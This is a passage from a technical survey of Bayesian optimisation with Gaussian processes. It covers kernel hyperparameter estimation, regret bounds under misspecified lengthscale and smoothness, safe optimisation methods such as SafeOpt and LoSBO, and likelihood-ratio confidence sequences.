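In one dimension, with an assumed smoothness of $\nu=5/2$ and a true smoothness of $\nu_0=3/2$, $B$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$, and the best regret exponent for EC-GP-UCB is 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the correct kernel. Over a million rounds, balancing $B$ against $\varepsilon$ requires $B\approx30$, while a user who believed that the draw was as smooth as the kernel assumes would choose a value near 3.

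## Estimating the kernel during optimisation

Users rarely know the lengthscale and amplitude in advance, so most optimisation software estimates them from the readings and repeats the estimate after every evaluation. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the kernel parameters $\theta$ that maximise the log marginal likelihood

$$\log p(\mathbf y_t\mid\theta)=-\tfrac12\,\mathbf y_t^\top(K_\theta+\sigma_\eta^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y_t-\tfrac12\log\det(K_\theta+\sigma_\eta^2I)-\tfrac t2\log2\pi.$$

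The first term is low when the readings are surprising under the kernel. The second penalises kernels that spread their probability over many possible data sets.

In the earlier one-reading example with lengthscale 1 and noise 0.1, the reading has variance $\sigma_f^2+0.01$ under the prior, so maximum likelihood sets $\sigma_f^2=y_1^2-0.01$, or zero if that is negative. A reading of 5 raises the standard deviation at $x=1$ from 0.80 to 3.97. With a fixed kernel, the reading's value would not affect the standard deviation. A reading of 0.05 gives an amplitude of zero, so the band has zero width everywhere. Starting with several random readings makes this less likely, but the fitted amplitude can still be far too small.

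Refitting the kernel to the data invalidates both regret proofs. Theorem 1 assumes that the computed mean and variance are those of $f$ given the data, which is no longer true when the same data also determine the kernel. The bounded-norm proof averages over functions drawn with a kernel chosen before the readings, whereas a kernel chosen afterwards may be the one that makes the noise look most like a real function. The meaning of the bound $B$ also changes with every refit, because the kernel defines the norm that $B$ limits.

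The simplest way to keep a convergence guarantee is to stop refitting the kernel. *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) proves convergence for a known kernel, and the result still applies if the user estimates the kernel parameters from a first batch and then holds them fixed. However, a poor first batch then affects the whole run.

### A function on which maximum likelihood fails

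Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, studies what happens when refitting continues. The setting is minimisation with exact readings, and the measure of success is the gap between the lowest value found and the true minimum. The algorithm is expected improvement, which evaluates the point where $f$ is expected to fall furthest below the lowest value so far, $m_n$, counting a higher value as zero improvement:

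$$\mathrm{EI}_n(x)=\sigma_f s_n(x)\,\tau\!\left(\frac{m_n-\mu_n(x)}{\sigma_f s_n(x)}\right),\qquad \tau(z)=z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z).$$

Here $s_n(x)$ is the posterior standard deviation for amplitude 1, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density.

With fixed kernel parameters, expected improvement closes the gap to the optimum at least as fast as $n^{-\min(\nu,1)/d}$, up to logarithmic factors, for every function of bounded norm. The best possible rate is $n^{-\nu/d}$. For $\nu=5/2$ in two dimensions, the exponents are $-0.5$ and $-1.25$. Expected improvement reaches the best rate, again up to logarithmic factors, if a fixed fraction of the inputs is chosen at random.

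The proof looks for a round in which nothing much can be gained. If $k$ small balls cover the domain, at most $k$ readings can be the first in their ball, and any other reading has a nearby predecessor and so a small $s_n$. The lowest value can also fall by more than $2R/k$ at most $k$ times, where $R$ bounds the norm of $f$. Among any $3k$ rounds there is therefore one with both a small standard deviation and a small improvement. The expected improvement at the chosen point is then small. It is at least as small at the true minimiser, which limits how far the minimum can be below $m_n$. The limit contains the factor

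$$(R+\sigma_f)\,\frac{\tau(R/\sigma_f)}{\tau(-R/\sigma_f)}.$$

The fitted amplitude makes this factor explode. For a fixed lengthscale and exact readings, maximum likelihood gives

$$\hat\sigma_f^2=\frac{\hat R_n^2}{n},$$

where $\hat R_n$ is the smallest norm of a function that passes through the readings, after subtracting a fitted constant. If $f$ has norm at most $R$, so does this function, and $R/\hat\sigma_f$ is at least $\sqrt n$. The ratio of the two $\tau$ values is 13 when $R=\sigma_f$ and over 90 million when $R/\sigma_f=5$, the smallest value possible after 25 readings.

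Bull shows that this can make the algorithm fail. Let $f$ be 0 on part of the domain, rise smoothly to a plateau of height 1 and contain a narrow dip to $-1$ somewhere on the plateau. Suppose the initial readings include a zero and miss the dip. As the amplitude estimate shrinks, an improvement on the plateau, where the prediction is near 1, becomes far less likely under the model than a tiny improvement in the flat region at 0. After finitely many rounds the algorithm stops sampling the plateau, so some small region there is never visited, and the dip can be placed in it. For any $\epsilon>0$ and any norm bound, Bull constructs a function of this kind on which, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the algorithm never gets within a fixed distance of the minimum.

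The theorem covers every kernel of finite smoothness in Bull's class, including the Matérn kernels, and any method of estimating the lengthscales within fixed limits. The function is easy to describe and quite reasonable to optimise, but it is constant on an interval, which has probability zero under the prior.

Bull fixes this by omitting the division by $n$ and setting $\hat\sigma_f=\hat R_n$. At a fixed lengthscale, this estimate never decreases as readings are added, and it never exceeds the norm of $f$. The algorithm then converges at the same rate as with fixed parameters for each function in the RKHS, provided that it explores the whole domain when all readings are equal. The constant in the rate depends on the function, because $\hat R_n$ can stay tiny until the algorithm finds a spike.

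If $f$ is a draw from the prior, $\hat R_n^2$ is close to $n$, so maximum likelihood gives about the right amplitude and Bull's estimate is too large by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. After 100 readings, Bull's estimate makes the band about ten times too wide. The two assumptions about $f$ therefore require different amplitude estimates, and the ratio between the estimates grows without limit as $n$ increases.

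### Infinite lengthscales

Bull kept the fitted lengthscale within fixed limits. Karvonen and Oates (2022) show in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* that without such limits the fitted lengthscale can be infinite. This happens when two or more exact readings all differ from the prior mean by the same constant, and the model then predicts that same difference everywhere with complete certainty.

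Two readings $a$ and $b$ with correlation $\rho$ and amplitude 1 are enough to see why. Apart from a constant, minus twice the log likelihood is

$$\frac{(a+b)^2}{2(1+\rho)}+\frac{(a-b)^2}{2(1-\rho)}+\log(1-\rho^2).$$

If $a=b$, the middle term vanishes and the logarithm tends to minus infinity as $\rho\to1$, so the fit always selects the longest lengthscale. If $a$ and $b$ differ slightly, the minimum is near $1-\rho=(a-b)^2/2$. With the squared-exponential kernel and readings of 1.00 at $x=0$ and 1.01 at $x=1$, the fitted lengthscale is about 100. These two readings then give a 95 per cent band of $1.02\pm0.0003$ at $x=2$.

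Karvonen and Oates call the estimate ill-posed because a small change in the data can cause a large change in the predictions. Fitting the amplitude at the same time does not prevent this, and neither does fitting a parametric mean function. They consider two remedies:

- Assuming some noise in the readings makes the estimate well-posed, because equal readings may then be a coincidence. It does not guarantee a finite lengthscale, though. Their numerical results suggest that the fitted lengthscale is still infinite if the assumed noise is large enough.
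- Placing a prior on the lengthscale and maximising the posterior can guarantee a finite lengthscale, but the prior then determines the answer when the data say little.

Lengthscale estimates are particularly unreliable during optimisation, because the first few readings may all fall on a flat part of the objective. Capone and colleagues point out that even with ordinary data, long and short lengthscales often fit a handful of readings about equally well. The likelihood then falls slowly on either side of its maximum, and the fitted lengthscale may be much too long.

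### Fitted amplitude when the smoothness is wrong

Fitting the amplitude can also help. If a Matérn model with a fixed amplitude assumes a smoothness $\nu$ above the true $\nu_0$, its reported standard deviation becomes too small by a factor of order $N^{(\nu-\nu_0)/d}$, as described earlier. Karvonen proves that, for $N$ exact readings spread evenly over a cube, the expected value of the fitted squared amplitude grows like

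$$N^{2(\nu-\nu_0)/d},$$

which is just enough to restore the right rate.

The fitted squared amplitude is an average over the readings. Each reading contributes the squared error of its prediction from the earlier readings, divided by the model's variance for that prediction at amplitude 1. If the model is too smooth, these ratios grow as readings accumulate, and so does the fitted amplitude. In one dimension with $\nu_0=3/2$ and $\nu=5/2$, it grows in proportion to $N$.

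Karvonen's result gives the rate but not the constant. The average lags behind the latest errors. If the ratio at reading $n$ were exactly proportional to $n^2$, the average would be a third of the latest ratio, and the band would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. The theorem also assumes evenly spread inputs, which GP-UCB does not produce.

For a fixed function, the effect depends on how rough the function is. *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020) bounds the fitted amplitude by a constant times $N^{(\nu-s)/d}$ for functions in the Sobolev space of order $s \le \nu+d/2$. For a function in the RKHS, where $s=\nu+d/2$, this is Bull's $1/\sqrt N$. The table below combines such bounds with the known worst-case error of the posterior mean. It shows the order of the largest error, in reported standard deviations, after 100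 evenly spaced exact readings in one dimension, with $\nu=5/2$ and all constants set to 1.

| True function | Amplitude fixed | Amplitude fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness 3, inside the RKHS | 1 | 10 |
| Smoothness 1, outside the RKHS | 10,000 | 10 |

With a fitted amplitude, the error grows no faster than $\sqrt N$ in both rows, which the 2020 paper calls "slow overconfidence at worst". Fitting therefore protects well against a kernel that is far too smooth, but it weakens the guarantee for a function that the kernel already suits.

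### Shrinking the lengthscale on a schedule

Berkenkamp and colleagues do not try to identify the lengthscale from the data. They attribute the problem to the stationary model, whose draws vary at a similar rate everywhere. Readings from one region therefore seem to determine the lengthscale for the whole domain, even when a narrow bump lies elsewhere. Averaging over a posterior for the lengthscale does not help, because that posterior concentrates on the wrong values.

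Their algorithm, A-GP-UCB, starts with a long lengthscale $\ell_0$ and a small norm bound $B_0$, and changes both over time with increasing functions $g$ and $b$:

$$\ell_t=\frac{\ell_0}{g(t)},\qquad B_t=b(t)\,g(t)^d\,B_0.$$

As shown earlier, shortening the lengthscale by a factor $g$ keeps every function in the RKHS and multiplies norms by at most $g^{d/2}$, so the factor $g^d$ in $B_t$ more than covers the increase. If $g$ and $b$ grow without limit, $\ell_t$ eventually falls to or below a lengthscale whose RKHS contains $f$, and $b(t)B_0$ reaches the norm of $f$ at that lengthscale. From then on, $f$ satisfies the assumption.

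Until then the band may not contain $f$, and the regret bound assumes the maximum regret of $2B$ in each round. With $g(t)=\log t$, one of the examples Berkenkamp and colleagues mention, correcting a lengthscale takes about 150 rounds if it is five times too long and about 22,000 if it is ten times too long. The user cannot tell when this phase has ended, and Capone and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical uses, which need a valid band from the start.

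After that phase, the schedule keeps shrinking the lengthscale and the algorithm explores more than it needs to. For the squared-exponential kernel the regret bound is of order

$$b(T)\,g(T)^{3d/2}\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+g(T)^d\,\gamma_T\sqrt T,$$

where $\gamma_T$ is the information gain for the initial lengthscale. With $g(t)=\log t$ and 1,000 rounds, the factor $g^{3d/2}$ is 18 in one dimension and about 2 million in five. The average regret still tends to zero, but in five dimensions the bound says nothing about a run of practical length. Using the sharper norm factor $g^{d/2}$ would replace $g^{3d/2}$ with $g^d$, about 16,000.

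The proof also needs a small correction. It uses the self-normalised bound with a kernel that changes from round to round, but the bound relies on Ville's inequality, which applies to a process built from a single kernel. If the schedule is fixed in advance, assigning a fraction $6/(\pi^2t^2)$ of $\delta$ to round $t$ corrects this and adds only a term of order $\log t$ under the square root. If the schedule depends on the readings, the proof must also cover every kernel that other readings might have produced.

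The practical versions do depend on the readings. They combine the schedule with a fitted lengthscale, for example by using the shorter of the fitted value and $\ell_0/g(t)$. They also use a reference regret such as $t^{0.9}$ to set the speed of the schedule, expanding the function space whenever the estimated regret falls below it.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the adaptive versions on a one-dimensional function that is almost linear except for one bump containing the maximum. Sampling the lengthscale from its posterior gave values about twice the true one, and GP-UCB stayed at the wrong peak. The adaptive versions found the bump almost as quickly as GP-UCB with the true parameters, though with more cumulative regret. On a four-parameter tuning problem for a classifier of handwritten digits, ordinary fitting worked just as well, and the schedule's only visible effect was extra exploration.

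### Keeping the longer lengthscales in play

*Theoretical analysis of Bayesian optimisation with unknown Gaussian process hyper-parameters* (Wang and de Freitas, 2014) describes an earlier method that also shortens the lengthscale, down to a known lower limit, whenever the posterior standard deviation at the chosen point falls below a threshold. The method's regret bound uses the information gain of the shortest allowed lengthscale, so it is no better than the bound for using that lengthscale throughout. Berkenkamp and colleagues ran a variant without the lower limit. It found good inputs but kept exploring, so its cumulative regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

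A-GP-UCB never returns to a longer lengthscale, even if the shorter ones bring no benefit. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, change this by running several copies of GP-UCB with different lengthscales on shared data. Their algorithm, LB-GP-UCB, works as follows:

1. The candidate lengthscales are $\ell_0e^{-i/d}$ for $i=0,1,2,\dots$, and shorter ones enter gradually. After $t$ rounds there are about $d\log g(t)$ of them.
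2. In each round, the algorithm picks the candidate whose theoretical regret bound would be smallest after one more use. Short lengthscales have faster-growing bounds, so they get fewer rounds.
3. It drops a candidate if its average reward is lower than another's by more than its own regret bound allows.

A lengthscale that is too long therefore remains a candidate only while it performs about as well as the others. The candidates are spaced closely enough that one is at most a factor $e^{1/d}$ shorter than the best lengthscale, which increases regret by only a constant factor.

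The regret bound of LB-GP-UCB is larger than that of GP-UCB with the best lengthscale by a factor of order $d\log g(T)$, compared with $g(T)^d$ for A-GP-UCB. With $g(t)=\sqrt t$, five dimensions and 250 rounds, these factors are about 14 and 990,000. The full theorem for LB-GP-UCB also adds a term to $d\log g(T)$ that does not grow with $T$. This term is $(\ell_0/\ell^*)^d\,d\log(\ell_0/\ell^*)$, where $\ell_0$ is the initial guess and $\ell^*$ is the best lengthscale. If $\ell_0$ is twice $\ell^*$ in five dimensions, the term is about 111, so the initial guess matters much more than the schedule in this example.

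Ziomek and colleagues also show that the information gain of a Matérn kernel grows by at most a factor of order $g^d$ when the lengthscale shrinks by $g$. Berkenkamp and colleagues had used a factor of order $g^{2\nu+d}$. For $\nu=5/2$ in two dimensions, halving the lengthscale multiplies the new bound by 4 and the old one by 128.

The experiments on LB-GP-UCB used a Matérn-5/2 kernel on four problems with one to five variables. On the one-dimensional problem and two materials-design tasks, maximum likelihood and posterior sampling got stuck at poor solutions. LB-GP-UCB did well on all three, while A-GP-UCB did well on some but explored too much. On the five-variable Michalewicz function, which is much rougher near its optimum than elsewhere, maximum likelihood chose lengthscales that were too long and A-GP-UCB chose ones that were too short. Ordinary fitting was likely to fail on these problems,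 so the results do not show how often it fails in general. LB-GP-UCB assumes a known noise level and a single lengthscale for all coordinates. An extension handles an unknown norm bound.

### Unknown smoothness has an unavoidable cost

A wrong Matérn lengthscale changes the norm of a function by at most a constant factor, so adapting to it need not change the exponent of $T$. A wrong $\nu$ changes the function space itself. Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, prove that no algorithm can be optimal for two values of $\nu$ at once. Suppose that in one dimension an algorithm has expected regret at most $\tilde R$ on every function in a ball of the smoother space. For some function in a ball of the rougher space with parameter $\nu_1$, its regret is then at least of order

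$$T\,\tilde R^{-\nu_1/(\nu_1+1)}.$$

The proof adds a narrow peak to a smooth function in a region where an algorithm with low regret takes few readings. The smooth function has its maximum in one part of the domain and values lower by $\Delta$ in the rest, so an algorithm with regret at most $\tilde R$ on this function takes at most $\tilde R/\Delta$ readings in the lower region. A rough function can have a peak of height about $2\Delta$ and width $\Delta^{1/\nu_1}$ in any of about $\Delta^{-1/\nu_1}$ places in that region, and detecting the peak takes about $1/\Delta^2$ readings where it is. If $\Delta$ is about $\tilde R^{-\nu_1/(\nu_1+1)}$, at least one place receives too few readings to detect a peak. If the peak is there, the algorithm's regret is about $\Delta$ in most rounds.

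The table gives the exponents of $T$ for an algorithm that is optimal on the smoother space. The last column converts the difference into a ratio of regrets over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Smoother $\nu$ | Rougher $\nu$ | Best exponent if the rougher $\nu$ is known | Lower bound without that knowledge | Ratio at $T=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/2 | 3/2 | 0.625 | 0.650 | 1.4 |
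| 3/2 | 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 1.8 |
| 5/2 | 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.806 | 2.2 |

Not knowing $\nu$ increases regret modestly. CORRAL, an existing method, divides the rounds among algorithms that each assume a different $\nu$, and its regret bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The user must choose in advance the value of $\nu$ at which CORRAL performs best. The known bound for regret balancing, the technique behind LB-GP-UCB, does not match the lower bound here.

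Practitioners often fit the smoothness anyway. In *ALAS*, Huang and Hua (2026) propose a kernel with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 that controls roughness, and they estimate $\alpha$ and the other parameters by marginal likelihood. Their regret theorem in one dimension gives an exponent of $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2(1+\alpha)}$ for $\alpha<2$, but it treats $\alpha$ as given, so it does not cover the algorithm they tested on problems with 3 to 30 variables.

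### Longer lengthscales in high dimensions

The schedules above protect against lengthscales that are too long. In problems with many variables, lengthscales have more often been too short in practice. Two random points in the unit cube have an average squared distance of $d/6$, so a lengthscale that seems moderate in two dimensions makes almost all points nearly uncorrelated in a hundred. BoTorch, a widely used library for Bayesian optimisation, had a default lengthscale prior with mean 0.5 regardless of dimension. The table shows the squared-exponential correlation at the typical distance for a lengthscale of 0.5 and for one that grows with $\sqrt d$.

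| Dimension $d$ | Lengthscale 0.5 | Lengthscale $0.5\sqrt d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| 100 | $3\times10^{-15}$ | 0.72 |

With a lengthscale of 0.5 in 100 dimensions, the uncertainty band stays at its prior width almost everywhere, no matter how many readings the budget allows, so GP-UCB gives no basis for choosing between unexplored regions.

Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, propose a log-normal lengthscale prior with median $4.1\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The prior is wide, so the data can still move the estimate a long way. With this change alone, standard Bayesian optimisation clearly outperformed specialised high-dimensional methods on several common benchmarks, including a vehicle-design problem with 124 variables and a tuning problem with 388. BoTorch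 has since adopted the scaled prior as its default.

A longer lengthscale shrinks the squared-exponential RKHS, so this prior moves away from A-GP-UCB's guarantees. The results suggest that many benchmark objectives vary much more slowly, or depend on far fewer variables, than the old default assumed. The results do not rule out a narrow peak that every method missed, because nobody knows the true maximum of the real-world tasks.

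Part of the old failure came from the numerical search for the maximum likelihood. The derivative of each correlation with respect to the lengthscale is proportional to the correlation, so if the search starts at a lengthscale where all correlations are near $10^{-15}$, the likelihood is flat and the search stays where it started. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies this problem for the squared-exponential kernel and finds that Matérn kernels are less prone to it because their correlations decay more slowly. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) also traces many failures to the starting values. It finds that maximum likelihood achieves state-of-the-art results without a lengthscale prior if the search starts from a suitable lengthscale.

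## Uncertainty bands that rely less on the prior

Even with the right kernel, the confidence band for a fixed function requires an upper bound $B$ on the function's RKHS norm, which fitting the kernel does not supply. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) review the known formulas for this norm and find none that gives an upper bound from ordinary prior knowledge. The Fourier formula shows that rapid variation increases the norm, but an engineer who knows how steeply a machine's performance can change does not know its whole spectrum, which the formula requires. Other formulas take the largest value over all finite sets of inputs, so any computation with finitely many inputs gives only a lower bound.

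Data also give only a lower bound on the norm. If the smallest-norm function through some exact readings has norm 4, then $B$ must be at least 4, but a narrow peak between the readings could make the true norm arbitrarily large.

Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing $B$ and doubling the guess as the run goes on. Suppose the true norm is 10, the first guess is 1, and the guess doubles each time the number of rounds grows tenfold. The guess passes 10 at round 10,000, and the band has no guarantee before then. After that, the guess keeps growing like $T^{0.30}$, which raises the exponent of the regret term $B\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ from 0.50 to 0.80 with the squared-exponential kernel. If the guess doubles at rounds 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million instead, this extra growth in regret almost disappears, but the guarantee starts only at round 100 million.

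### Safe optimisation

If the uncertainty bands are invalid early on, an ordinary optimiser incurs some regret. Invalid bands are much more serious when the algorithm must never evaluate an input where $f$ is below a threshold $h$, for instance because those controller settings would crash a robot.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a few inputs that the user knows to be safe. It also requires a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on the slope, so that $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$, where $d$ is the distance between inputs. The algorithm adds $x'$ to its safe set if some safe input $x$ satisfies

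$$\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the lower edge of the band. Among the safe inputs that could be the maximiser or could help to enlarge the safe set, it evaluates the one with the widest band. If the lower edge is too high anywhere in the safe set, the algorithm may test an unsafe input.

The implementations that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues examined replaced the proven multiplier with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Users could find a constant that works by trial and error, but each error would be an accident that the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

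To test the constant 2, they generated 100 functions of norm 10 with a squared-exponential kernel and used the same kernel in the regression. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings. The band missed the function somewhere in an average of 2,727 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. The standard deviation would be 4,453 if the band always failed on 27 per cent of the functions and never on the others, so whether it fails probably depends mostly on the function. The readings all came from $[0,1]$, but the check covered $[-2,2]$, so some failures may lie far from any data. There the band is about $\pm2$, although a function of norm 10 can reach 10.

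They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions. "Final performance" is how far $f$ is above the threshold at the input with the highest prediction, as a fraction of how far the maximum of $f$ is above it.

| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
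| Valid formula, $B=2.5$ (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, $B=10$ (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Valid formula, $B=20$ (too large) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 that the paper highlights come from the worst function in the first row. In the second row, the average rate of unsafe runs is within the permitted 1 per cent, but the guarantee should hold for each function separately, and the worst function had 1,338 unsafe runs.

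A correct $B$ prevented every violation but made the band wide. With an assumed noise variance of 0.01, the posterior standard deviation at the starting input is 0.1 after one reading, so the lower edge there is about 1 below the prediction if $B=10$ and about 2 below if $B=20$. Unless the starting value is well above the threshold, that reading is not enough to establish that any other input is safe.

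### Replacing the norm bound with a slope bound

The Lipschitz-only method in the last row, LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety rule. It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known size $E$ and that $L$ is a valid limit on the slope. After the reading $y_{t-1}$ at $x_{t-1}$, it adds every input $x$ with

$$y_{t-1}-E-L\,d(x_{t-1},x)\ge h.$$

Every such input is safe, because $f(x_{t-1})\ge y_{t-1}-E$ and $f$ can fall by at most $L\,d(x_{t-1},x)$ between $x_{t-1}$ and $x$. The guarantee involves no probability. LoSBO still uses the GP band to choose which safe input to try next, but a wrong kernel cannot make it unsafe, and the user can refit the kernel or tune the band's multiplier without affecting safety. SafeOpt, by contrast, made unsafe choices in 943 of 10,000 runs on its worst function when the assumed lengthscale was four times too long.

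A slope bound is a weaker assumption than a norm bound. For the squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and lengthscale $\ell$, a function of norm $B$ has slope at most $B/\ell$, so $L = B/\ell$ is a valid slope bound. But a function with bounded slope can have infinite norm, as the earlier bump with lengthscale 0.2 does under the kernel with lengthscale 0.5, even though its maximum slope is only 3.03.

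Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, in control engineering, $L$ can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. The 2024 experiments instead set $L$ by computing the steepest slope of each test function on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent. They therefore show how LoSBO performs when $L$ is right, but don't test whether $L$ can be obtained in practice. The other assumption, that the noise has a maximum size, is false for Gaussian noise, and the experiments used uniform noise.

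LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search reaches the best input it can safely reach. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues suspect that it explores some functions badly, though they found none in their experiments. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, maximises the upper edge of the band within the balls that make up the safe set, so it doesn't need a grid over the whole domain. They ran it on problems with up to ten variables.

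### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that a slope bound may be no easier to obtain than a norm bound. They keep the norm bound $B$ and estimate it. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings up to noise. Each function is a sum of about 500 kernel curves. The readings determine the weights of the curves centred on the observed inputs, and the other centres and weights are random. The algorithm discards the functions with roughly the 78 largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as $B$. A neural network may raise this value, but the guarantee does not depend on the network.

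With these settings, the theorem gives at least 99 per cent confidence that $B$ exceeds the true norm with probability at least 90 per cent. It assumes that the norm of $f$ and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a prior on $f$ and essentially makes the setting Bayesian. The method therefore replaces a known $B$ with a belief about which sums of kernel curves are typical.

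In their test, the estimate was too low for two of 200 functions, well within the permitted 10 per cent. The test was not very demanding, at least for the early rounds, because the test functions had norms between 1 and 10, while a typical generated norm before any readings is about 13. This figure follows from using 500 curves with weights uniform between −1 and 1, which gives an average squared norm of $500/3$.

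The method can also estimate separate norms on small cubes around the readings. The norm on part of the domain is never larger than the norm on the whole domain, and the target is often steepest in the unsafe region, so local norms allow less cautious exploration. On a real pendulum, the algorithm improved two controller settings in 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

### A confidence set for any function

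Neiswanger and Ramdas keep the Gaussian process as a calculating device and drop the assumption that it describes $f$. Let $\mathcal L_t(f)$ be the Gaussian likelihood of the first $t$ readings if the function is $f$. They compare the prior density of $f$ with its posterior density:

$$R_t(f)=\frac{\text{prior}(f)}{\text{posterior}_t(f)}=\mathbb E_{g\sim\text{prior}}\left[\frac{\mathcal L_t(g)}{\mathcal L_t(f)}\right].$$

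The second form still makes sense for infinitely many inputs, where densities are undefined. $R_t(f)$ is large when the data make $f$ much less plausible than it was under the prior.

At the true function $f^*$, this ratio is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. A new reading $y$ multiplies each likelihood ratio by $p(y\mid g)/p(y\mid f^*)$. Since $y$ has density $p(y\mid f^*)$, the expected value of that factor is

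$$\int p(y\mid f^*)\,\frac{p(y\mid g)}{p(y\mid f^*)}\,dy=1.$$

Averaging over $g$ preserves this property, whatever prior the user chose and however the algorithm picks its inputs. Ville's inequality, which also appears in the proof for bounded-norm functions, then gives a probability of at most $\delta$ that $R_t(f^*)$ ever reaches $1/\delta$. The sets

$$C_t=\{f\in\mathcal F:\;R_t(f)<1/\delta\}$$

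therefore contain $f^*$ in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mathcal F$ is a class of functions that the user believes to contain $f^*$. Such a sequence of sets is a confidence sequence.

For a GP prior, the condition $R_t(f)<1/\delta$ is the same as

$$\sum_{i\le t}\frac{(y_i-f(x_i))^2}{\sigma_\eta^2}\;<\;2\log\frac1\delta+S+2I_t,$$

where $I_t$ is the information gain of the readings and $S=\mathbf y_t^\top(K_t+\sigma_\eta^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y_t$ is the measure of surprise from the discussion of Student-t processes. **Surprising data widen this set**, whereas they leave the usual band unchanged. In the running example with noise 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, a reading of 1 at $x=0$ gives the interval $1\pm0.34$ for $f(0)$, and a reading of 5 gives $5\pm0.59$. The ordinary 95 per cent band has a half-width of 0.20 there in both cases, so even for the unsurprising reading the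 set is about 1.7 times as wide.

### What the function class contributes

The condition on $f$ involves only its values at the measured inputs. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function, a reading at $x=0$ does not constrain $f(1)$. Constraining it requires a restriction on $\mathcal F$, such as a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant, that relates $f(1)$ to $f(0)$. The prior no longer determines whether the set is valid, but it still affects the set's size.

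For computation, Neiswanger and Ramdas restrict the functions implicitly. They raise the prior variance in the numerator of $R_t$ by a factor $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a "belief parameter" unrelated to the information gain $\gamma_T$. On $n$ inputs with kernel matrix $K_n$ and function values $\mathbf f$, this adds

$$\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,\mathbf f^\top K_n^{-1}\mathbf f$$

to the left side of the condition and $n\log(1+\gamma)$ to the right. Because the added term is proportional to a squared RKHS norm, the belief parameter acts as a soft norm bound, and $f^*$ may now leave the set with probability greater than $\delta$. Ville's inequality still limits that probability to

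$$\delta\,(1+\gamma)^{-n/2}\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{2(1+\gamma)}\,\mathbf f^\top K_n^{-1}\mathbf f\right).$$

The table applies this to the function with $f(0)=1$ and $f(1)=0$, for an assumed lengthscale of 3 and a first reading of 1 at $x=0$. The ordinary 95 per cent band at $x=1$ runs from 0.27 to 1.60 and almost always misses the true value of 0.

| Belief parameter $\gamma$ | Band at $x=1$ | Limit on the probability of failure |
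|---|---|---|
| 0 | unbounded | 5% |
| 0.01 | −10.2 to 12.1 | 5.2% |
| 1 | −0.7 to 2.6 | 27% |

With $\gamma=0.01$, the protected band is almost 17 times as wide as the ordinary one. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives a band of useful width that happens to contain the truth, but the guarantee is weak.

Their main simulation used $\gamma=0.01$. They drew one function from a squared-exponential prior with lengthscale 1 and variance 1.5, then assumed lengthscale 3 and variance 1. As mentioned earlier, the ordinary band stayed too narrow in this experiment, while theirs contained the function in every plot, from 3 to 60 readings. Their proof at $\gamma=0$ does not extend unchanged to this simulation. The drawn function has infinite norm under the longer lengthscale, so the upper bound on the failure probability becomes uninformative as the inputs fill the domain.

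They also used the lower edge of their band to search for a minimum. With a misspecified prior, the standard algorithm kept sampling near $x=10$ and missed the minimum near $x=-3$, which their version found. With the right prior, both found the minimum, but the standard algorithm found it sooner. In ten repetitions of 50 steps on the two-dimensional Branin function, a common benchmark, their version converged faster than the standard one when the lengthscale and variance were deliberately wrong.

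The exact guarantee requires independent Gaussian noise with a known variance, because otherwise the factor for each new reading need not average 1. When the true noise was larger than assumed, the band failed at some stages of the simulation. One proposed fix is to replace $R_t$ with $R_t^{0.75}$, which keeps the inequality valid and removed the visible failures. With $\delta=0.05$, this is the same as leaving $R_t$ alone and choosing $\delta=0.018$. If $f(0)=1$ and the true noise standard deviation is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the interval for $f(0)$ after one reading misses about 9 per cent of the time without the change and about 6 per cent with it, both above the 5 per cent target.

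### Giving the data less weight

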